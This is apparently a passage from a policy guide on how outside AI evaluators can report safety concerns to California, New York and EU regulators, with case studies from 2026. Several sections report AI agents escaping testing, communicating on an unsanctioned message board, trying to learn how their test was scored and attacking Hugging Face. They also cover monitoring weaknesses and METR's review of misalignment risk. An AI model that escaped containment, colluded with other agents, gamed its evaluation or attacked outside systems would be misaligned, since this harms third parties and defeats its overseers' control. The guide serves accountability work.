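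The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still considered the remaining penalty excessive, arguing that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final act does not include this period. A developer that corrects its system card the day after an evaluator complains has therefore still broken the law, although the correction may make the violation less severe. An evaluator can warn the developer first without letting it avoid liability.

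The penalty may matter less to a large company than the publicity and cost of a lawsuit. Investors and customers are likely to notice if California accuses a developer of lying about catastrophic risk.

#### Showing that the developer is covered

A complaint should explain why the company is a large frontier developer. Revenue is usually the easier part to show. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 can become a large developer on 1 January 2027.

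Training compute is harder to determine because companies often keep it secret. In January 2026, LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, and the attorney general can investigate companies that have not disclosed their figures. An evaluator who does not know how much compute a company used can cite any document in which the company accepts that SB 53 applies to it, such as a framework published to comply with the act.

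#### Investigations and other laws

SB 53 does not describe how the attorney general should investigate, but California's Government Code lets heads of state departments subpoena documents and witnesses when they investigate possible violations. The attorney general can use this power before filing a lawsuit, so an evaluator's complaint should name the documents that would settle the matter and the people likely to have them.

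The power is less useful against dangers that involve no violation of the law. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over such dangers, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over them. SB 53 provides only for a penalty after a violation, but the attorney general can try to get an injunction under other state laws, as in the case against OpenAI. An evaluator who wants a court to change a developer's behaviour should therefore explain how the conduct might also be unfair, deceptive or harmful to the public under those laws.

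### Following up a report

Cal OES does not have to acknowledge a report from the public or update the reporter, who may hear nothing for months. The AI Office, by contrast, has set itself deadlines for replying to whistleblowers.

A public-records request will not usually help. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: incident reports to Cal OES, developers' internal-use summaries and reports from covered employees. The Legislature's reason was that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a working cyberattack, but it hardly justifies refusing to tell people whether anyone has read their report, since the office could tell them without disclosing anything sensitive.

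The exemption applies to the reports themselves, so other records may be available. An evaluator could ask Cal OES for its written criteria for choosing which public reports to review, or for any existing count of reports received and reviewed. The office might cite other exemptions, but a request about procedure is more likely to succeed than one for a developer's report.

SB 53's list of documents exempt from public disclosure does not include ordinary complaints to the attorney general. The state's general records law should usually protect them, because it exempts complaints to the attorney general and the office's investigations. An evaluator worried about exposure should still mark the confidential parts.

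The exemption restricts what the state must release but does not stop evaluators from publishing their own reports. A researcher with no confidentiality obligations can file with Cal OES and publish the same text on the same day, minus anything that would help an attacker. Publishing creates a public record, which filing alone does not, so journalists or legislators can ask what the state did about the report.

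#### The yearly totals

The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for Cal OES's first yearly report and lists none filed before then, so there is no official total yet for incident reports from developers or the public.

The report to the Legislature and the governor will contain anonymised and aggregated information. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An evaluator is unlikely to recognise their own case in it, unless there were so few incidents that the totals reveal individual cases.

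The attorney general must produce a separate yearly report from the same date, but only about reports from covered employees. Neither report has to include an evaluation firm's complaint that a developer has published a false system card, because Cal OES will count only incidents and the firm is not a covered employee. Both offices could voluntarily publish the number of other complaints they receive, which would help show whether outsiders were using these routes and whether officials were paying attention.

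### Changes to the law

The Legislature does not appear to have changed SB 53's reporting rules in 2026. In May, the legal database Counsel Stack still had the original wording of the relevant section, including "may review". In November, the governor's office was still recommending wider incident reporting.

Two other laws signed in 2026 could give some evaluators official standing. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes them:

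- SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess the safety and risk of AI models and systems.
- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

Cal OES could use these schemes to identify reporters whose evidence deserves prompt review. An evaluator should not assume that joining either one brings prompt review or protection from retaliation unless the rules expressly say so.

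In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft further safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch". The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. They would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

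A shutdown power would make a report to California much more valuable, because an evaluator with evidence of an imminent catastrophe could ask the state to stop the model. Wider incident reporting could also help if it covered near misses or serious test results, which the current definition mostly leaves out. But the recommendations that the governor's office highlighted do not include a duty to review reports from the public, so Cal OES would have no obligation to read a warning, even one that justified a shutdown.

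The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, but an urgent one passed by a two-thirds vote can take effect immediately. Evaluators who want mandatory review of their reports, or protection for making them, have the best opportunity to ask while legislators are drafting that bill.

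## Reporting in New York from January 2027

New York's system will closely resemble California's when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to a state office, the attorney general will enforce the act, and no official will have to read an outsider's report. The main difference for evaluators is that New York's office can make rules, and it could use this power to give outside experts a better way to report concerns.

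Older guides to the act may be out of date. The law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the original version, whose coverage depended partly on how much a company spent on training a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, Senate bill S. 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). S. 8828 repealed and replaced the original text, so a report should cite the new section numbers, 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law.

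### The new office and its public form

The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the governor introduced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

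DIGIT must set up a mechanism for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The form must contain the same four questions as California's, so an evaluator can reuse a California report almost unchanged. The evaluator should add a sentence on how the developer builds, deploys or operates the model in New York, since the act applies only to models built, deployed or operated there.

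The public cannot use the form yet. DIGIT opened a portal on 10 November 2026, but only for large developers to register. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the department as saying members of the public can report incidents "once in effect", meaning from January 2027. The act sets no separate deadline for opening the form. If the form isn't ready by then, an evaluator can write to DIGIT directly and keep proof of the date.

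DIGIT "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public, exactly as in California. The act also requires DIGIT to consider sending incident reports to the attorney general "as appropriate". An evaluator could argue that an official must therefore at least read a public report, because DIGIT cannot sensibly consider forwarding one that nobody has opened. DIGIT could reply that the more specific words "may review" prevail, and a court would probably agree.

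New York also has less financial reason than California to ignore outsiders. Large developers must pay proportionate shares of DIGIT's operating expenses, so DIGIT can recover the cost of extra staff from them.

### What an evaluator can do before January

Until the form opens, the most useful route in New York is the attorney general's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. Attorney General Letitia James urged AI workers to use it in September 2026. She also invited reports from other people with information about possible violations, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). That group should include contracted testers. A researcher who has used only the public product can also try the portal, but the guidance is for workers with inside knowledge.

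The RAISE Act's duties do not apply yet, so a complaint made now must concern another law. The alert mentions New York's SHIELD Act, which requires companies to take reasonable care of private data, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An evaluator could therefore complain today about a developer that has left New Yorkers' personal data exposed, but an evaluator who has found only that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon would struggle to show that the developer had broken either law.

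California's form is already open, and the state defines a critical safety incident the same way New York does. An evaluator with evidence of an incident should file it with California now and send the same report to DIGIT in January. The New York act does not limit the public form to incidents that happen after the act takes effect, although the attorney general probably could not seek a penalty for a developer's failure to report before then.

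If a large developer has promised a safeguard in its framework but still hasn't installed it on 1 January 2027, the developer is violating the act from that date. An evaluator who notices in December that the safeguard is missing should save a copy of the framework and repeat the test in the new year.

### What DIGIT can do with a report

DIGIT may pass an incident report to "other governmental entities". California's act lists the recipients, all of them American. New York's does not, so DIGIT could arguably send a report to the EU AI Office as well as to Cal OES. This might help a tester in the United States, whose federal trade-secret immunity covers reports to state officials but probably not to the AI Office. The tester could report a suspected violation to DIGIT and let it decide whom else to tell.

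DIGIT's wide power to share reports could also expose the reporter. Before sharing a report, DIGIT may consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, but it does not have to, and the act does not mention the risk to the reporter. An evaluator should ask DIGIT to remove their name before it shares the report. New York's public-records law does not cover incident reports, even after DIGIT has shared them.

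From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and senior legislators a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The act does not expressly require DIGIT to publish the report. DIGIT may include anything else it considers relevant to model safety, so it could also state how many public reports it received but did not review. The report must include any changes to the act that DIGIT recommends, which gives evaluators a reason to tell DIGIT about problems they have had with the form.

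DIGIT can penalize developers only over registration. After notice and a hearing, it can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a large developer operates without a disclosure statement or fails to correct false information in one. Penalties for a full year would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. DIGIT can also charge the developer any unpaid share of its expenses. The act does not expressly let DIGIT demand a model's logs, order a safeguard or stop a release.

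Registration helps evaluators because DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. An evaluator can cite the list instead of gathering evidence of a company's size, which a complaint in California may require. If a company that should be on the list is missing, the evaluator can report that to DIGIT, which can act on it alone.

### The attorney general's penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The violations are the same as in California.

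Three violations could cost a developer up to $7 million in New York, compared with up to $3 million in California. But the developer would argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court has already penalised an earlier one, and the New York act does not settle this point.

James has created the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to bring such cases. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that she announced it on 17 November and was still hiring for it. The unit will also enforce other AI safety laws and develop policy proposals. Evidence of a false statement or a broken promise should go to the attorney general, with a copy to DIGIT if the same events include an incident.

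A complaint should mention any pattern of violations, because section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business. The RAISE Act leaves remedies under other laws intact. An injunction could do more for safety than a penalty, since it could require the developer to change its conduct.

Individuals cannot sue under the RAISE Act, so an evaluator cannot use it to sue a developer for misreporting test results. People can still bring claims under other laws, such as a negligence claim by someone injured by a model.

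The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. An evaluator who reports that an agent escaped during their own test should expect the developer to blame the test environment. The report should include records of how both sides configured that environment.

### How DIGIT could create a channel for evaluators

Section 1429 allows DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the act, including rules on running the public form. DIGIT may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples, which are not exhaustive, are information after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to DIGIT.

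The table shows which changes DIGIT could probably make without new legislation.

| Change | Could DIGIT make it by rule? |
|---|---|
| Review every public report that includes logs or repeatable test results | Yes, because the act already lets DIGIT review public reports |
| Acknowledge evaluators' reports and reply by a set date | Yes, as part of running the form |
| Require developers to file each version of their framework | Yes; the act gives this as an example |
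| Require developers to forward outside evaluators' reports | Probably, as an additional reporting requirement |
| Require developers to report near misses and serious test results | Possibly, but developers could say that this evades the act's definition of an incident |
| Require evaluators to report serious findings themselves | Doubtful, because the act's duties fall on developers |
| Protect evaluators from retaliation | Very doubtful; the act has no whistleblower clause to implement |

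Requiring developers to forward evaluators' reports to DIGIT would probably help most. DIGIT would receive the evaluator's own words, and the evaluator would not have to breach a confidentiality agreement. If a developer withheld a report, the attorney general could argue that it had failed to transmit a document required by the act. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million.

Requiring evaluators to report would solve the contract problem more directly, because confidentiality agreements often allow disclosures "required by law". But developers would probably challenge such a rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down an agency's smoking restrictions because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the Legislature. A developer could make the same argument against new duties for companies and people the RAISE Act barely mentions.

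DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet. New York agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and accept comments for at least 60 days before adopting it, so a reporting channel created by rule is unlikely before March 2027. Evaluators can write to DIGIT now, while it is still designing the form.

#### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a larger change in a bill introduced at the end of October 2026. It would require independent examiners, licensed by the state, to assess developers' safety practices and risk assessments. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), developers would also have to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours, DIGIT could limit the computing power they use for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt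 dangerous activities.

The wider reporting duty would cover many findings of danger that has not yet caused harm. For example, an evaluator could start the 72-hour reporting period by showing a developer that its model had become much better at designing weapons. The licensing scheme could also give evaluation firms an official role. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to review it.

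The bill's value for reporting depends mainly on whether examiners could send serious findings straight to DIGIT without the developer's permission. New York's current legislative session ends in December 2026, so the sponsors will need to reintroduce the bill in January if it has not passed.

### Accepting a federal reporting standard

Federal law could change both state channels, and the least disruptive way is one the states already allow. DIGIT, like Cal OES, can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. According to the law firm Davis Polk, DIGIT can approve either federal laws or guidance for this purpose. The standard must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

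California could accept a federal rule with a ten-day deadline, which would be stricter than its own 15 days, but New York probably could not, because its deadline is 72 hours. Both states could accept a federal 72-hour deadline if the rest of the rule was strong enough.

A developer that chose to report under a federal standard would have to send DIGIT copies of its reports at the same time as it sent them to the federal authorities, so New York would still see them. California's act does not require copies.

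Accepting a federal standard would change very little for an outside evaluator. It would replace only the developer's duty to report incidents. The public forms would stay open, and developers would still have to follow their frameworks and avoid false statements.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It created a task force to challenge laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that California's and New York's acts could be prime targets. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. It is doubtful that the commission has that power, since its job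 is to regulate communications.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down, a federal agency with authority to override it, or an act of Congress. Almost a year after the order, California's act was still in force and New York was preparing to enforce its own.

Even a successful lawsuit might leave the public forms open. A ruling that a state cannot force companies to publish safety frameworks, for example, might not affect the forms, because they require nothing from developers. Under New York's act, the remaining provisions also survive if a court strikes one down. An evaluator should therefore keep using a state form unless a court order clearly closes it.

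Congress could override both acts completely. The administration's National Policy Framework for AI calls for Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. A House bill, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (H.R. 5388), would stop states for five years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, but supporters can reintroduce it. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

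A ban on enforcement might let DIGIT and Cal OES keep receiving reports, but the agencies could do much less with them. The ban could also weaken evaluators' legal protection. California's general whistleblower law and the federal trade-secret immunity both depend on a suspected violation of law, and a developer would argue that nobody can violate a state duty that Congress has overridden. The ban would affect New York's Labor Law section 740 less, because that section also protects reports of dangers to the public.

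### One national channel or several

Supporters of a single national system argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage American innovation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

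A good national channel would help evaluators too. They could file once, and fewer offices would hold copies of sensitive test results. One office would receive reports about every developer and might notice the same flaw in several models. A federal agency could also compare findings about weapons or cyberattacks with classified intelligence, which state officials seldom see.

The main objection is that evaluators have no comparable federal channel. If Congress overrode the state laws before creating one, evaluators would lose two imperfect channels. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia warned Congress of "disastrous consequences" if it blocked state laws and left AI unregulated.

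A single channel would also depend on one administration's view of the risk. Spangler notes that Trump has called worst-case AI scenarios a "hoax", and an agency whose leaders agreed might not read evaluators' warnings. With separate state offices, an evaluator can still report to DIGIT if Cal OES ignores them.

The argument that state laws form a patchwork is weak for incident reports, because New York and California ask the same questions about the same kinds of incident. The largest difference is the developer's deadline. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* argues that states can create a consistent national framework by aligning their laws, without federal regulation. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that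 financial regulators already use. This would provide much of the benefit of a national channel and keep the state offices open.

Congress could also create a federal reporting channel and leave the state ones open, which would give evaluators a third place to report. If the federal reporting standard were strict enough, California and New York could accept it under their existing laws, and developers wouldn't have to follow three sets of reporting rules.

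## How outside findings reached regulators in 2026

New York's reporting channels do not open until January 2027, so the evidence on how reporting works comes mainly from California and the EU. Four cases from 2026 are documented well enough to follow: an allegation that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's review of an Anthropic risk report. There is no public evidence that an outside evaluator's report to a regulator started an official inquiry in any of them. The authorities seem to have relied mostly on published documents, news reports and what the companies told them.

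### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying risk. Within about a week, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching the model without the safeguards the framework requires at that level.

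Anyone could have made the allegation by comparing the framework with the safety report that OpenAI published at the launch. Because the group did not need to test the model, it had no confidentiality agreement to break or access to lose.

The missing safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if its high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report, which set out this condition, clarified the intended meaning.

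Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI accepts that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

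OpenAI's reply is not very convincing. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify changes to its framework. A sentence in one model's safety report is a poor substitute for that, and it appeared only when OpenAI needed the exception. OpenAI's position would be stronger if it could show that it had read the rule this way before the launch. The factual dispute is harder to settle from public documents, and an outside evaluator who had measured how long the model could work unaided might have helped.

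A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office therefore knew of the allegation by 10 February, whether or not anyone had filed a complaint. It does not appear to have announced any action in the ten months since. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected the allegation, are still investigating it or never looked at it.

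In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. In its new Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers for its next major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered that its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks.

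The September allegation is easier to check than the February one because readers can see whether a system card contains a tier. OpenAI might say it assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, but leaving the results of those assessments out of its transparency reports could be a separate violation. OpenAI's two frameworks also complicate complaints about the company. The February allegation concerned the Preparedness Framework, whereas Forlini treats the May document as the one the law requires. A complaint should specify which document binds the company and why.

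### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, was the first outsider to detect it. The company reported the attack to the FBI and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the agents' role on 21 July.

#### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to Altman. California and New York did not sign. The attorneys general took their facts from news reports, Hugging Face's technical timeline and OpenAI's own announcement. They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others, and asked it to preserve 11 categories of material.

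One category covers concerns, complaints and recommendations about additional safeguards for model testing. If an outside evaluator had warned OpenAI in writing about its test environment, the company should now be preserving that warning, even if the evaluator never contacted a regulator. A warning given only in a meeting might have left no record to preserve. The letter's demand about retaliation covers only "OpenAI personnel", so it offers outside evaluators less help.

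The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. Evaluators should take seriously the risk that publicity leads to such requests, because these tests are one of the main ways to find out how dangerous a model is. A company that expects officials to object may run fewer of them or disclose less about the results.

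#### METR's investigation

METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour later in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. There is no public sign that METR also filed a report with California or the AI Office. Its findings came too late for the attorneys general's letter.

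Other groups could use the details once they were public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, mentioned the 1,200 agents in a September update and questioned whether OpenAI's nonprofit was supervising the company as independently as its restructuring agreements intended. California's attorney general had negotiated one of those agreements, so the same facts were relevant to a second set of obligations, separate from those under SB 53. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR also testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

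The attack also changed what OpenAI wanted from the law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the Legislature does not appear to have acted on it.

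#### California's inquiry and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. He sued on 16 November, 118 days after the company's announcement and 47 days after the subpoena.

The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. The state does not appear to be making a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption does not cite the act, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which is the unfair-competition rate and far below SB 53's maximum. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and the state can use a breach of another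 law to show that a practice was unlawful.

OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Misleading statements could add many more violations, and the state also wants restitution and any profits from the alleged misconduct. But the most important remedy for safety is probably a court order. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. SB 53 does not provide for such an order, which may be one reason the state chose older laws. Another may be the emergency office's view that the attack was not reportable.

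The state nevertheless uses the kind of evidence that would support a complaint under SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, including a promise of continuous monitoring in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Nine months earlier, The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking a different promise in the same framework. Nothing public links that accusation to the lawsuit, but the state evidently thinks a broken framework promise is worth bringing to court.

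It is unclear whether the lawsuit relies on METR's investigation, though the state may well have read it. The complaint includes METR's figures of about 1,200 and 700 agents, but OpenAI's own account of the attack reportedly gives the same figures. In the complaint's introduction, the California Attorney General credits "OpenAI and third parties" with identifying similar attacks, without naming the third parties, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI.

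In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the lawsuit, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. A dated, written warning from an evaluator could help prove that the company knew, if it showed that OpenAI had heard about a weakness before July.

#### What the state learned by asking

In July, KQED wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that did not disclose it. By November, California had a figure for one company, OpenAI, which had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents, according to Xinhua. An outside evaluator who investigates a single attack with the developer's permission has little chance of finding the 50 or so incidents that OpenAI had not made public.

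The state did not get everything it wanted from the inquiry. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. So even an authority that can demand documents may need someone outside the company to tell it which documents exist.

OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the publication of detailed technical and independent reports as evidence of the company's transparency. A developer can use an outside investigation in its own defence even if the findings are unflattering. Evaluators should expect this and publish a clear account of what the company did not let them see.

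### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission's inquiries followed disclosures by the developers. Within days of the Hugging Face announcement, Anthropic and Meta reported escapes similar to OpenAI's, according to The Next Web. The AI Office sent its formal requests for information after finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

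There is no public evidence that a report from an outside evaluator prompted any of this. The clearest outside contribution was the scientific panel's questions, which may have been shaped by the experience of members from evaluation organisations. But the panel held its special meeting in October, more than two months after the attacks became public.

A confidential report could also have played a part without anyone outside the Commission knowing. The AI Office could have learned of the RubyGems incident this way, for example, though OpenAI may have told it informally, or officials may have read about it in the news.

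The Commission has moved more slowly than California, which had already sued OpenAI by the time Bloomberg reported the Commission's plans. The Commission also had a somewhat harder task, since the AI Office's enforcement powers were new and lawyers disagreed about how far they applied to unreleased models. California avoided that kind of problem by using laws that were not written for AI.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

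METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Misalignment means that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

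Part of this judgement rested on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. METR thought these examples showed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but readers cannot check whether METR interpreted them correctly. Evaluators depend on developers for access, so they have a reason to be gentle with them. This makes METR's criticism easier to believe than its reassurance.

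The review would be hard to turn into a complaint in California. Anthropic's claim is unlikely to count as a false statement about catastrophic risk, because METR broadly agreed with it. Weak evidence for a correct conclusion violates SB 53 only if the company promised stronger evidence in its framework. The review may matter more in the EU, where Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice and must keep its risk assessments accurate. The AI Office could also use the review to make a specific request for the withheld examples.

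No authority appears to have announced a response to the review by early December. METR could publish its opinion of the examples but not the examples themselves. An authority would learn much more from a confidential filing that included the examples, though METR's agreement with Anthropic would have to permit it.

### Publication compared with filing

The table compares the cases by how long authorities took to respond in public.

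| Finding | Who made it | How authorities learned of it | Public response and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex released without promised safeguards | Midas Project | Public allegation and a journalist's questions | No announced action after ten months |
| Attack on Hugging Face (United States) | Hugging Face, with later investigations by OpenAI and METR | Report to the FBI, company announcements and news coverage | Letter from 15 attorneys general 13 days after OpenAI's announcement; California's lawsuit after 118 days |
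| Escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents (EU) | Mainly the developers and the victims | Company disclosures and OpenAI's incident report | Scientific panel's special meeting 80 days after OpenAI's announcement; formal investigations reportedly planned after 136 days |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's risk report | METR | Published review | No announced action after about six weeks |

An outsider who publishes a finding reaches every authority at once, without having to prove a professional connection to the developer or match the facts to a definition. The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI acted within two weeks on public information. They have no role in SB 53 or the AI Act, so a report to Cal OES or the AI Office might never have reached them.

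The Midas Project's finding and METR's October review were both public, but neither led to any announced action. The attack on Hugging Face had an identifiable victim, whereas the other two findings concerned a missing safeguard and inadequate evidence. Actual harm to another company probably mattered more than how officials heard about it, but there are too few cases to separate the two effects.

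Filing is better suited to evidence that an evaluator cannot publish, such as the withheld examples in Anthropic's report or a tester's results on an unreleased model. In a filing, the evaluator can also ask an official to do something specific, such as request a named document before the developer deletes it. A published report reaches the developer and the regulator at the same time, so the developer can prepare its answer before any authority asks a question.

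The public record does not show how often people file, because neither California's incident reports nor the AI Office's whistleblower reports are public. Even if 20 testers had used the whistleblower tool in 2026, these four cases might look the same. The absence of known filings is therefore only weak evidence that evaluators ignored the formal channels or that the channels failed those who used them.

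Cal OES's first yearly report may later show some contact between outside evaluators and regulators. More could come out in California's lawsuit, because OpenAI can ask the state to hand over evidence. If an evaluator did contact Bonta's office in confidence, the company may find out before the public does.
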